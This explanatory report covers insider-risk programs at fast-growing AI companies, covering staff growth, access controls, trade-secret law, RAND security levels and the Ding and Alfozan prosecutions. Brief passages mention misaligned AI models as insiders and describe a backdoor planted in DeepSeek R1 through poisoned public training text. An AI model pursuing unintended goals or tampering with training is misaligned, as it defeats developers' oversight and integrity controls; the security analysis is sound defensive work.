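# Building insider-risk programs at fast-growing AI companies

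## What an insider-risk program does

An insider-risk program is an organization's effort to prevent, detect and handle harm by people with legitimate access to its systems, premises or information. Intelligence agencies, banks and defense contractors have run such programs for decades. The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are building theirs while hiring very quickly, and their most valuable property is information that much of the staff must handle every day. Perimeter defenses against outside attackers offer limited protection against insiders, who, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes, start with valid credentials and a working knowledge of the systems.

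### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises companies on security, defines "insider" broadly. Its *Defining Insider Threats* includes anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. That covers employees, contractors, vendors and air-conditioning repair workers. It also covers former staff, such as a researcher who still remembers her work after leaving.

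*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, so a loyal employee is not an insider. CISA's definition suits a program better, because the company has to set rules for everybody before it knows who, if anyone, will do harm. Martin and Mercer's account of insider risk is still useful. They define it as the harm likely to result from trusting people with access if the organization takes no further action.

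Most insiders who cause harm do so through carelessness, through malice or on behalf of a government.

- A careless insider means no harm. CISA's example is an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor.
- A malicious insider acts for personal gain or out of a grievance. The TrojAI report cites a Chinese news story, relayed by Reuters, about an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by tampering with code. Little about the incident is public.
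- A state-compromised insider works for a government that has recruited, coerced or placed them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn of states that use deception to get their people into remote jobs.

Martin and Mercer think that insiders directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, can do the most damage. The types overlap in practice, since a careless engineer who talks too freely with a friendly "recruiter" may be serving a foreign service without knowing it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), an earlier version of their article, therefore places insiders on several scales: how deliberate the act is, how far an outsider steers it, how well the insider hides it, how much access the insider has, and whether the intention formed before or after joining. Most known insiders turned after joining. Well-trained plants are likely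 to be missing from the case files, but the pattern is still a strong reason not to rely only on checks at hiring.

Established insider-risk programs deal with people, but some researchers now extend the term "insider risk" to software. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), for example, applies it to AI models with goals their developers did not intend.

### What an AI company has to protect

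Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, compares the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would pay only the running cost. But the files for a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing someone transferring a copy out. Most staff can also use a model through an interface that doesn't give them access to the files.

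The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing models from Meta and Mistral. These findings are compatible because in both of RAND's cases the developer had already shared the model with selected outsiders. The record is somewhat reassuring about break-ins, but less so about leaks by people who hold a copy legitimately.

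Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how for training models, have no such bulk to protect them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. An important idea may fit into a few sentences and can leak through a screen in a café or a conversation at a party. Such leaks are serious because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to estimates for language models from 2012 to 2023.

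A well-resourced competitor that steals a method can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Unlike a stolen model, a stolen method doesn't give the thief a working system immediately, and it is of little direct use to anyone without chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some methods are in certain respects worth more than any single model. This is a problem because methods are also much harder to guard.

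Misuse of conversation logs, the stored records of what users typed and what the system answered, usually harms customers, who may have confided a medical problem or pasted in a confidential contract. Some staff have good reasons to read some logs, such as investigating abuse or fixing a fault. But an employee who reads a log improperly can cause harm even without downloading it.

Strategic plans cover launch dates, prices, fundraising and negotiations. Executives know them, but so do assistants, finance staff, lawyers and outside advisers. These plans go out of date quickly, and they leak more easily in conversation with a journalist or rival than as files.

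An insider-risk program also protects the integrity of training, which means that nobody has secretly altered the data, the code or the resulting model. An insider can tamper with these without sending any data out of the company, so a cap on outgoing data would not catch it. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that in 2025 a lone outsider planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that its developer used for training. An employee with access to the training data could add such text directly, without relying on the developer to collect it.

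### One case, from hiring to departure

The stages of a program are easiest to see in a single case. The engineer here is invented, and so are the figures.

When a candidate applies for a job making models run faster, the company first vets her. It confirms her identity, degrees and past employment, and asks about outside work and ties that could expose her to pressure. Gekker and colleagues stress the limits of ordinary background checks, and a clean result is in any case weak evidence about how she will behave in her third year in the job.

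When she starts, the company grants her need-to-know access, which covers only what her current work requires. She can send requests to a model and measure its speed, but she cannot copy its weights. If a task requires copying them, a second person has to approve it, a control known as two-party authorization. The company logs her actions on sensitive systems with her name and the time.

Fourteen months later, over two consecutive weekends, she opens 300 design documents from a project she does not work on and uploads a compressed file to a personal cloud account. Software compares this activity with her usual habits and her team's, and raises an alert on the second Monday, nine days after the first download. This interval is called the time to detection, and much of the harm an insider can do depends on its length.

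An analyst now has to decide whether the alert means anything. This step, called triage, is needed because honest people often do odd things. If a company has 4,000 employees and its software wrongly flags half a percent of them each week, the analysts face 20 false alarms a week and more than a thousand a year, perhaps for one real thief. So the analyst first looks for an innocent explanation, such as the employee having changed teams or a colleague having asked her for help. In this case neither happened, and human resources has her resignation letter from Friday.

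The alert leads to an investigation. Lawyers decide what the company may legally examine, preserve the evidence and determine who needs to know. HR staff check how the company has treated similar conduct before and sit in on the interview. Investigators inspect her laptop and trace the file.

If she was backing up notes and copied the documents by mistake, the company has the copies deleted, corrects the permissions that let her open them, and closes the case with nothing added to her record. If she meant to take the methods to a competitor, the company can dismiss her, demand the files back, sue, or refer the case to prosecutors. If there are signs that a foreign government is involved, the company would normally call the FBI before confronting her, because an interview would warn whoever is directing her.

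She is leaving regardless of the finding, so the company ends her access, recovers its equipment, reminds her of her confidentiality duties and reviews her last weeks of activity. CISA revised its main insider-threat guide on September 9, 2026. The additions include material on adverse separations, meaning departures on bad terms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes such departures as a period of elevated risk.

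### Who runs it

The chief security officer's department usually runs the program because it owns the logs and the alerts. But the department could not have handled the engineer's case alone. Security staff saw the download, human resources had her resignation letter, and her manager knew what her job involved, but each of these facts looked innocent by itself. Only the lawyers could say how far a search could legally go.

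CISA published guidance on building such a team on January 28, 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, the members may include insider-threat analysts, human resources, legal counsel, information security, physical security and operations, and the team may bring in police, outside investigators or mental-health professionals when a case needs them. Mental-health professionals are relevant because CISA's idea of insider harm includes violence, and because an employee in distress may need help more than an investigation.

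CISA divides the team's work into four phases. In the planning phase, the team decides which assets matter most and how much risk the organization will accept. The organizing phase includes teaching staff what to report and to whom. In the execution phase, the team brings information from across the organization into one place for analysis. It then maintains the program by revising the rules and extending them to new lines of business, which is continuous work at a company that adds teams every month. CISA also calls for strict confidentiality throughout, because the team collects sensitive facts about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

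The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body for frontier AI developers, likewise tells firms to set up insider-threat detection programs.

### What makes information a trade secret

When an insider takes information, the company's legal remedy often depends on whether that information was a trade secret. The federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers nearly any business, scientific or technical information, in any form. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, breaks the test into three parts:

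1. The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

An insider-risk program can also provide legal evidence, because confidentiality agreements, access limits and logs help show that a company took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret. If every employee and contractor can see the company's training methods, a defendant can easily argue that it did not. But the measures only have to be reasonable, and the Ninth Circuit does not require prosecutors to prove that the secret never got out.

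A researcher who leaves a company may take the skills and talents she developed on the job, but facts she memorized can be trade secrets if they pass the test. A particular recipe for mixing training data might qualify as a secret, while a general feel for which experiments will work might count as skill, and plenty of knowledge lies somewhere between. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. The statute defines misappropriation as acquiring, disclosing or using a secret. An insider who corrupts a training run may do none of these, so a prosecutor would need some other law.

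### What the RAND security levels measure

RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale, SL1 to SL5, that ranks protections for model weights by how strong an attacker they should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should likely stop | Examples of measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training, access logs |
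| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Logs of all sensitive interactions, tracking of weight copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat program, approval by more than one person, automated anomaly detection |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Advanced insider-threat program, occasional integrity tests of employees, hardware limits on output rate |
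| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone, weights on a completely isolated network except in production use |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for insider risk. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company can therefore meet SL2 and still have no effective defense against a disgruntled engineer. SL3 is the first level designed to stop one. Defending against an insider working for a major intelligence service requires SL4 or SL5, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

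The scale rests on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of them specialists in insider threats, although the wider group agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The interviewees agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND did not say which level a given company needs.

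Because the scale covers only the theft of weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel one for algorithmic secrets, ISL1 to ISL5. Insider-threat programs again start at the third level, along with formal data classification. Higher levels compartmentalize knowledge more strictly, so that fewer people know all of it. A company may choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

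## How rapid hiring and an open research culture weaken the usual controls

Several of the insider controls in RAND's SL3 depend on people knowing one another. Anomaly detection needs a record of how each employee normally works, and a second approver is useful only if she can tell an odd request from an ordinary one. Frontier AI developers have little of this knowledge because so many of their staff are new. Need-to-know access is also harder to apply when researchers expect to read each other's work freely. Employees who joined for a cause may later find that it conflicts with the company's instructions, which makes their loyalty harder to judge.

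### How fast the companies have grown

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI grew from 375 to 770, and Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, grew from 150 to 275.

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's share-registration filing. So at most 18% of the September 2026 workforce was already there at the end of 2024.

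OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people. Palazzolo's organization chart, *OpenAI*, last updated on July 16, 2026, still lists roughly 4,500. Hiring may be behind plan, or the chart's figure may be old.

The share of newcomers at such a company follows from two numbers. Suppose it had N employees a year ago, a fraction *a* of them have since left, and headcount has multiplied by *g*. It now has *g*N employees, of whom (1 − *a*)N were already there a year ago. The share with less than a year's tenure is therefore

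1 − (1 − *a*)/*g*

If headcount doubles in a year and a tenth of last year's staff leave, 55% of employees (1 − 0.9/2) will have joined within the past year. If headcount triples, the share is 70%. With the same departures and no growth, it is 10%. Growth affects this share much more than turnover does. When headcount doubles, raising departures from 10% to 20% increases the share only from 55% to 60%.

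The table applies the formula to the published headcounts, assuming that a tenth of the starting staff left in each period. Some periods are shorter than a year, so the share of staff with under a year's tenure would be a little higher.

| Company | Period | Headcount | Growth factor | Share who joined during the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February to late 2023 | 375 to 770 | 2.1 | 56% |
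| Cohere | January to late 2023 | 150 to 275 | 1.8 | 51% |
| Anthropic | January to late 2023 | 85 to 300 | 3.5 | 75% |
| Anthropic | December 2023 to end of 2024 | 300 to 940 | 3.1 | 71% |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to December 2025 | 940 to 2,300 | 2.4 | 63% |
| Anthropic | December 2025 to September 2026 | 2,300 to 5,300 | 2.3 | 61% |

The least reliable number in the table is Anthropic's headcount for late 2023. One Fortune article gives fewer than 200, and another, Fortune (2025), gives around 500. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, an outside estimate, gives 617 for that year. The table uses 300 because Pasricha, in *Anthropic*, dates that figure to December 2023. Both Fortune articles give about 2,300 for December 2025.

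Company-wide shares of newcomers can differ from those on a particular team. Fortune describes Anthropic as "undergoing hypergrowth" (headcount roughly doubling or more within a year) and mentions heavy hiring of salespeople, customer support engineers and marketing staff. The research groups may therefore have longer average tenure than the table suggests, while other teams will have shorter tenure. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would triple its international workforce that year and expand its applied AI team fivefold, according to OODA Loop. If a team grows fivefold in a year and a tenth of its original members leave, 82% of the resulting team are newcomers.

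### What growth does to the controls

Monitoring software that looks for unusual behavior first needs a record of what is usual. If it needs three months of history per person, a company that doubles steadily over a year will lack enough history for about 18% of its staff at any moment. In a company that triples, the figure is about 26%, and without growth it is under 3%. The software can compare a new engineer with her teammates instead, but when half the team is also new and projects change every few months, the team has no settled pattern to compare her with. Analysts then face more false alarms about new staff, or they loosen the thresholds and miss more real incidents.

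Managers have a similar problem because warning signs such as money trouble, a grievance or a sudden change in working hours show up as changes, and a manager cannot see a change in someone she met recently. She can have known an employee for a year only if both have been at the company that long. If every manager in the doubling company has been there for at least a year, this is true of at most 45% of manager-employee pairs. If managers are as new as everyone else, it is true of about 20%, and each reorganization lowers the share further.

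Excess access builds up mainly among people who stay. An engineer who joined when the company had 85 people and everyone could open everything may have changed teams three times since. Each new team gave her the permissions she needed, but nobody removed the old ones, because her former managers had moved on and removing the wrong permission would have disrupted somebody's work. Newcomers can also get excess access if a hurried administrator sets up their account by copying a colleague's. In their review of known cases, Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them, which some insiders at a company like this would already have.

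Rapid growth makes it less likely that anyone will notice warning signs in an employee. This applies to veterans as well, because their new managers and teammates do not know what they were like two years ago. Growth does not make newcomers more likely to steal than veterans. Most known insiders turned malicious after joining, so a long-serving employee with wide access may well be the greater danger.

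The pace of hiring is partly a choice. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had grown from 300 people to about 800 in the first seven or eight months of the year and then slowed down. A year at *g* = 1.2 would bring the share of newcomers down to 25%. But the last two rows of the table show that the slowdown didn't last. Revelio Labs counted 954 active job postings at Anthropic in 2026.

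### Open research inside the company

In a fully open research culture, any engineer can read the shared code base, any employee can join and search the chat channels, and rank and team make little difference to what a person can access. Universities work in much the same way, and many AI researchers trained in them.

An open research culture has real benefits. A researcher whose training run fails can search for the error and find that a colleague has already solved it. Teams duplicate fewer experiments, and people outside a project catch mistakes that its members no longer notice. Openness is especially useful during rapid growth, because new hires can learn from old discussions without taking up experienced colleagues' time. Martin and Mercer, who approach the subject from personnel security, also say that high trust within an organization has widespread benefits beyond any reduction in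 insider risk.

Openness can even help against insiders who sabotage work or act recklessly. Tampering with training code is harder to hide if 200 colleagues read that code than if four do, and a team that quietly skips a safety test is more likely to be noticed if more people can see its work. Secrecy protects methods from theft, but it reduces the number of people who could notice these problems.

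When all staff can read internal documents, the risk of a leak grows with headcount. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can read a document has one chance in 10,000 per year of leaking it, independently of the others. With *n* readers, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. For 300 readers that is about 3% a year. For 5,300 readers it is about 41%, even though no individual has become less trustworthy. If the company limits the document to the 40 people who need it, the chance is 0.4%. Old chat messages are a particular problem because new hires can often read them. If a researcher explained a training method to 300 colleagues in a chat channel in 2023, everyone hired later can read the explanation too, unless somebody closed the channel.

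Open access also makes theft harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Breaking into a restricted folder leaves a trace that stands out, but reading widely in an open system is what the company encourages. An employee may have months to choose what to take before she copies anything to a personal account. If a method fits into a few sentences, she can remember it without copying anything.

Companies cannot solve this by restricting engineers the way they restrict customers. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* explains that a company can confine its users with automatic rules, whatever they type, but its engineers need broad and finely varied access to do their jobs. So companies rely on code review and on having several people approve sensitive commands, both of which take human labor. According to the essay, insiders also cannot keep probing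 the defenses as an anonymous outsider can, because a company that catches them may fire them or have them arrested. That threat does little to deter insiders from gathering information at a company whose rules let employees read everything.

Growth also strains human reviews. If 55% of a company's staff have been there less than a year and it picks reviewers at random, about 30% of reviews pair two newcomers. If 70% are new, the share rises to 49%. Reserving reviews for veterans avoids this but gives them more work, since the company that triples in size has more than two newcomers for each veteran.

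A commenter on the same essay observes that most software firms deny developers unrestricted control of live servers and databases, even though it would let them ship features faster. Engineers can evidently work under limits, but restricting who can read research has a drawback that restricting server access does not. An engineer without access to a server knows what to ask for, while a researcher who never hears of another group's result doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

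Whether to hide a method from colleagues depends largely on how long it would stay valuable as a secret. Secrecy slows the company's own work. That may be worthwhile if rivals would need two years to work out the method themselves, but it achieves little if they would need only four months. The case for openness is therefore strong for general tools, failed experiments and safety findings, and weak for the few methods that give a company its lead. However, researchers often can't tell which kind they have until some time after they have posted it.

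### Staff who joined for a cause

Anthropic's purpose is part of its legal structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit and says the company must balance it against stockholders' financial interests. Someone who takes a job at such a company because she thinks AI is dangerous has a reason beyond her salary to protect the model weights from theft, and she may be quicker to report a colleague who is careless with them.

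She may also judge the company by the same conviction and find that it falls short. Martin and Mercer describe a widely accepted model that breaks trustworthiness into four dimensions: benign intentions toward the person or organization placing the trust, integrity, competence and consistency. A committed idealist may do very well on the last three, and her references will confirm it. But her good intentions are toward humanity, and they extend to the company only as long as she thinks it serves humanity. If management signs a contract or releases a model that she considers reckless, she may refuse to work on it, give documents to a journalist, or go to a regulator. Another equally sincere employee may publish a model's weights in the belief that powerful models should belong to everyone.

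These acts differ greatly in the harm they do and in how the law treats them. Going to a regulator may be a protected disclosure, a report of danger or wrongdoing for which the law forbids retaliation, while publishing the weights cannot be undone. A program built to catch people who steal for money will handle both badly, because it looks for debts, job offers and foreign contacts, and the idealist may have none of them.

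Insider risk driven by conviction also comes in bursts. The leak calculation above assumed that employees act independently, which is roughly right when the motive is greed or private misfortune, but a policy that offends a shared belief affects hundreds of people in the same week. Anthropic plans to give employees a class of stock that has no economic rights but lets them vote on certain limited matters. This might give some dissent a formal outlet, but the co-founders will hold a separate share carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally.

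There is little good evidence on how often insiders act for a cause rather than for money or out of resentment. Organizations seldom report insider cases, because they fear for their reputations and most jurisdictions don't require it, so researchers work from a skewed sample. Court records in particular will overstate theft for profit, which prosecutors can charge, and understate quiet refusals and leaks that broke only a contract. Researchers have found correlations between deliberate insider harm and traits such as narcissism, aggressiveness and a desire for control, but applicants can hide these traits in an interview, and many people who have them never harm their employer. Martin and Mercer draw on case histories without giving counts by motive, and they concede that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited empirical basis. A company therefore has no sound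 basis for claiming to know that its staff are safe because they believe in the mission.

### Pay and offers from rivals

Money can weaken loyalty even when nobody intends to steal. Suppose a rival spends $2 billion a year on training models, and a researcher's know-how would cut that by 5%. She would be worth $100 million a year to the rival even without any new ideas. That figure doesn't separate the value of her own skill from that of her employer's trade secrets. Egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave a network, can't stop her from sharing what she remembers.

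Her current employer has to pay accordingly. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards. This accounting cost differs from what people took home, and a few very large packages could account for much of it. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% on a year earlier, EconoTimes reports. Stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million, so stock made up nearly four-fifths of the combined increase.

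High pay should weaken one motive for theft, since an engineer with several million pounds has less need of a bribe. Shares also tie her wealth to the company's success, and they give her a reason to stay if she would lose some by leaving. But a rival can offer to replace whatever she would forfeit, and her wealth depends less on the company once she can sell her shares. According to Sacra, Anthropic launched an offer in February 2026 that let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, at a valuation of about $350 billion. Former staff could take part because they had kept the shares they already owned when they left. A public listing makes shares easier to sell than an offer like this does.

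Rapid growth can also create resentment over pay. Sacra puts Anthropic's valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025. By the sale eleven months later, it was more than five times as high. Two engineers who do the same job and received share grants of the same dollar value at those two dates could now hold stakes that differ by a factor of about five, before dilution. Even if the later hire is well paid, they may resent the gap, because grievances at work usually start when people compare themselves with colleagues. A recruiter from a rival can offer to close that gap.

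Even before pay reached these levels, it didn't keep some of the field's most knowledgeable people from leaving. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, as Pasricha notes, and Anthropic has since employed other former OpenAI staff in several departments. Palazzolo also mentions that senior technical and research leaders have left OpenAI in recent years. Changing employers is legal and often good for research. For an insider-risk program, though, it means that some of the people who know a company's methods best will eventually work for a competitor, whether or not they take any files.

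## Criminal cases at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied company files to a personal account and founded a competing start-up in China while still employed there. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. The other prosecution with a detailed public record is that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial, so most of what is known about his conduct is the prosecution's version.

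### How Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centers where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the hardware and the software platform. The files he took described both but did not include a trained model.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced Ding's indictment in 2024, explains how the files left Google. Ding allegedly copied material from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors say this got past Google's data loss prevention system, which checks outgoing files for confidential material. Such software often recognizes a file by its label, origin or digital fingerprint,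 and a newly made PDF may have none of these. The uploads may also have been harder to notice because Google laptops routinely connect to Google services.

The table shows the copying alongside his dealings with two Chinese companies, neither of which he disclosed to Google. The dates come from the indictment, except those for the December download and the Shanghai application, which come from China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

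| Date | Files and concealment | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | First upload to the personal account | |
| June 13, 2022 | | A start-up's chief executive emails him about a job as chief technology officer |
| October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023 | | He stays in China and joins meetings to raise money for the start-up |
| May 2, 2023 | Last of the periodic uploads, for a total of more than 500 files | |
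| By May 30, 2023 | | He has founded his own company and acts as its chief executive |
| November 24, 2023 | | He presents that company to investors in Beijing |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning; a colleague scans his badge at a Google building while he is in China | Around this time he applies to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government |

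The copying lasted 346 days by these dates. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* gives 18 months, ending in April 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a first upload in May 2022. He took about ten files a week on average, based on the indictment's figures. The total was more than 2,000 pages, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Copying on this scale would not have triggered an egress limit meant to stop someone from moving terabytes of model weights.

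Google had several of the standard controls, and Ding got around each of them with little effort. He had signed an employment agreement and a code of conduct, and prosecutors say he broke both. The badge reader could record only that someone had presented his card. If he was also logging in from China that week, comparing badge records with login locations would have exposed the contradiction, but someone has to set up that comparison in advance. Need-to-know access would have helped only slightly, because he worked on the systems whose plans he took.

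Google eventually detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The Justice Department did not explain in its 2024 announcement what had alerted the company. Google probably didn't notice the uploads as they happened, since Ding still had his job and his badge in December 2023, about 18 months after the first upload. Google's records were more useful afterwards, when investigators could date the first and last uploads and count the files. Such evidence can support a prosecution even when nobody looked at the logs in time to prevent the loss.

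### From fourteen convictions to seven

A grand jury indicted Ding on March 5, 2024, on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding asked the court to dismiss those counts, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria refused because the statute does not require a government to have taken part.

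The defense argued at trial that the documents weren't trade secrets, and the jurors had to mark on the verdict form which ones they thought were. They took three hours to convict the former Google worker on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

In June 2026 Chhabria denied Ding a new trial but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved an intent to benefit the Chinese government. On August 20 he ruled that they had not and overturned the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The theft convictions stood. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according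 to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description offers security teams little reassurance, because the theft continued for most of a year at one of the world's best-resourced technology companies.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The sentence also included a fine, which Miller (2026) reports as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* and Business Today (2026) reports as $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing.

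On October 19, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups, and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of equity or debt in any of the five. They may hurt a start-up's backers more than a short prison sentence hurts its founder, but they came more than four years after Ding's first upload. It remains unclear how much of Google's design the Chinese companies received or used.

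### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and legal US resident since 2020, joined OpenAI in July 2025 after five years at Meta. His online profiles described him as an engineering lead on OpenAI's platform for AI agents, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). His job did not entitle him to use the executive conference room where OpenAI's leaders discussed research and product plans and briefed government officials.

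*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before the other events, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people, where high-level meetings took place, and where external partners usually met. The Justice Department says he also asked about building addresses and room calendars.

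Between September 24 and September 30, someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife asked for help building a continuous audio recorder with live listening, an encrypted memory card and a power-only USB connection. Later prompts concerned a second, voice-activated unit, and then a third. Investigators tie the account to Alfozan through references to his own chatbot account, shared identifiers and internet addresses. The complaint does not charge his wife, and it is not known whether the chatbot was ChatGPT.

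OpenAI believes the recorder was placed in the room on or about September 28. The room had no camera then, but cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan nearby from 2:18 to 6:30 that afternoon, and on ten days in September. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the figure as a half-dozen occasions.

On September 30, OpenAI's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which searches rooms for hidden devices, swept the conference room. It found a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and who had planted it. The company then called the FBI.

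Over the next nine days, OpenAI restricted Alfozan's access to its systems and parts of the office, suspended his network access, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It has not published the date of each step. It also installed a camera in the conference room. At 1:20 p.m. on October 5, the camera recorded a man whom the FBI identifies as Alfozan entering and looking behind the television, where the recorder had previously been.

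On the same day, he allegedly left a bag in a printer room. Security staff found his wallet and identification in it, along with a second circuit board of the same make, and removed the board. He collected the bag the next day and sent the company a list of things he said had been stolen, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and a pair of sunglasses. The items quoted from that list do not include a circuit board. The FBI arrested him and OpenAI dismissed him on October 9.

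After the arrest, OpenAI said it had so far seen no sign that he had improperly opened or taken model weights, source code or customer data, ABC News reported. The statement did not mention strategy or unpublished research, which a microphone in an executive meeting room picks up in conversation. However, Forlini reported that neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of any leak.

### What caught the recorder, and what missed the preparations

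The physical sweep found the device quickly, about two days after it was installed if OpenAI has the date right, but luck may have played a part. If a company sweeps a room every 30 days and an insider plants a device on a random day in between, the device will stay there for 15 days on average, and the chance of finding it within two days is only one in 15. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether the September 30 sweep was routine or a response to an earlier suspicion. A sweep finds only devices left in the room, so it would not catch somebody recording a meeting on a phone.

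None of the earlier signs is known to have raised an alarm. Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had noticed Alfozan's questions to the internal assistant before the sweep, and had received no reply when it published. It would not be surprising if nobody had noticed, because at a company with thousands of staff, people ask about meeting rooms all day, and an engineer walking past one is not suspicious. The questions and the repeated visits look worse together, but one was in a chat log and the other in video footage, and somebody would have needed a reason to compare them. A simpler remedy would be to apply the calendar's permissions to the assistant, so that an engineer who cannot book the executives' room cannot ask the assistant who meets there.

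The alleged design work took place on a family member's chatbot account, which ordinary workplace monitoring would not cover. If the chatbot had been OpenAI's own, the company might have had a record of the conversation, but reading customers' chats to monitor employees would raise serious problems.

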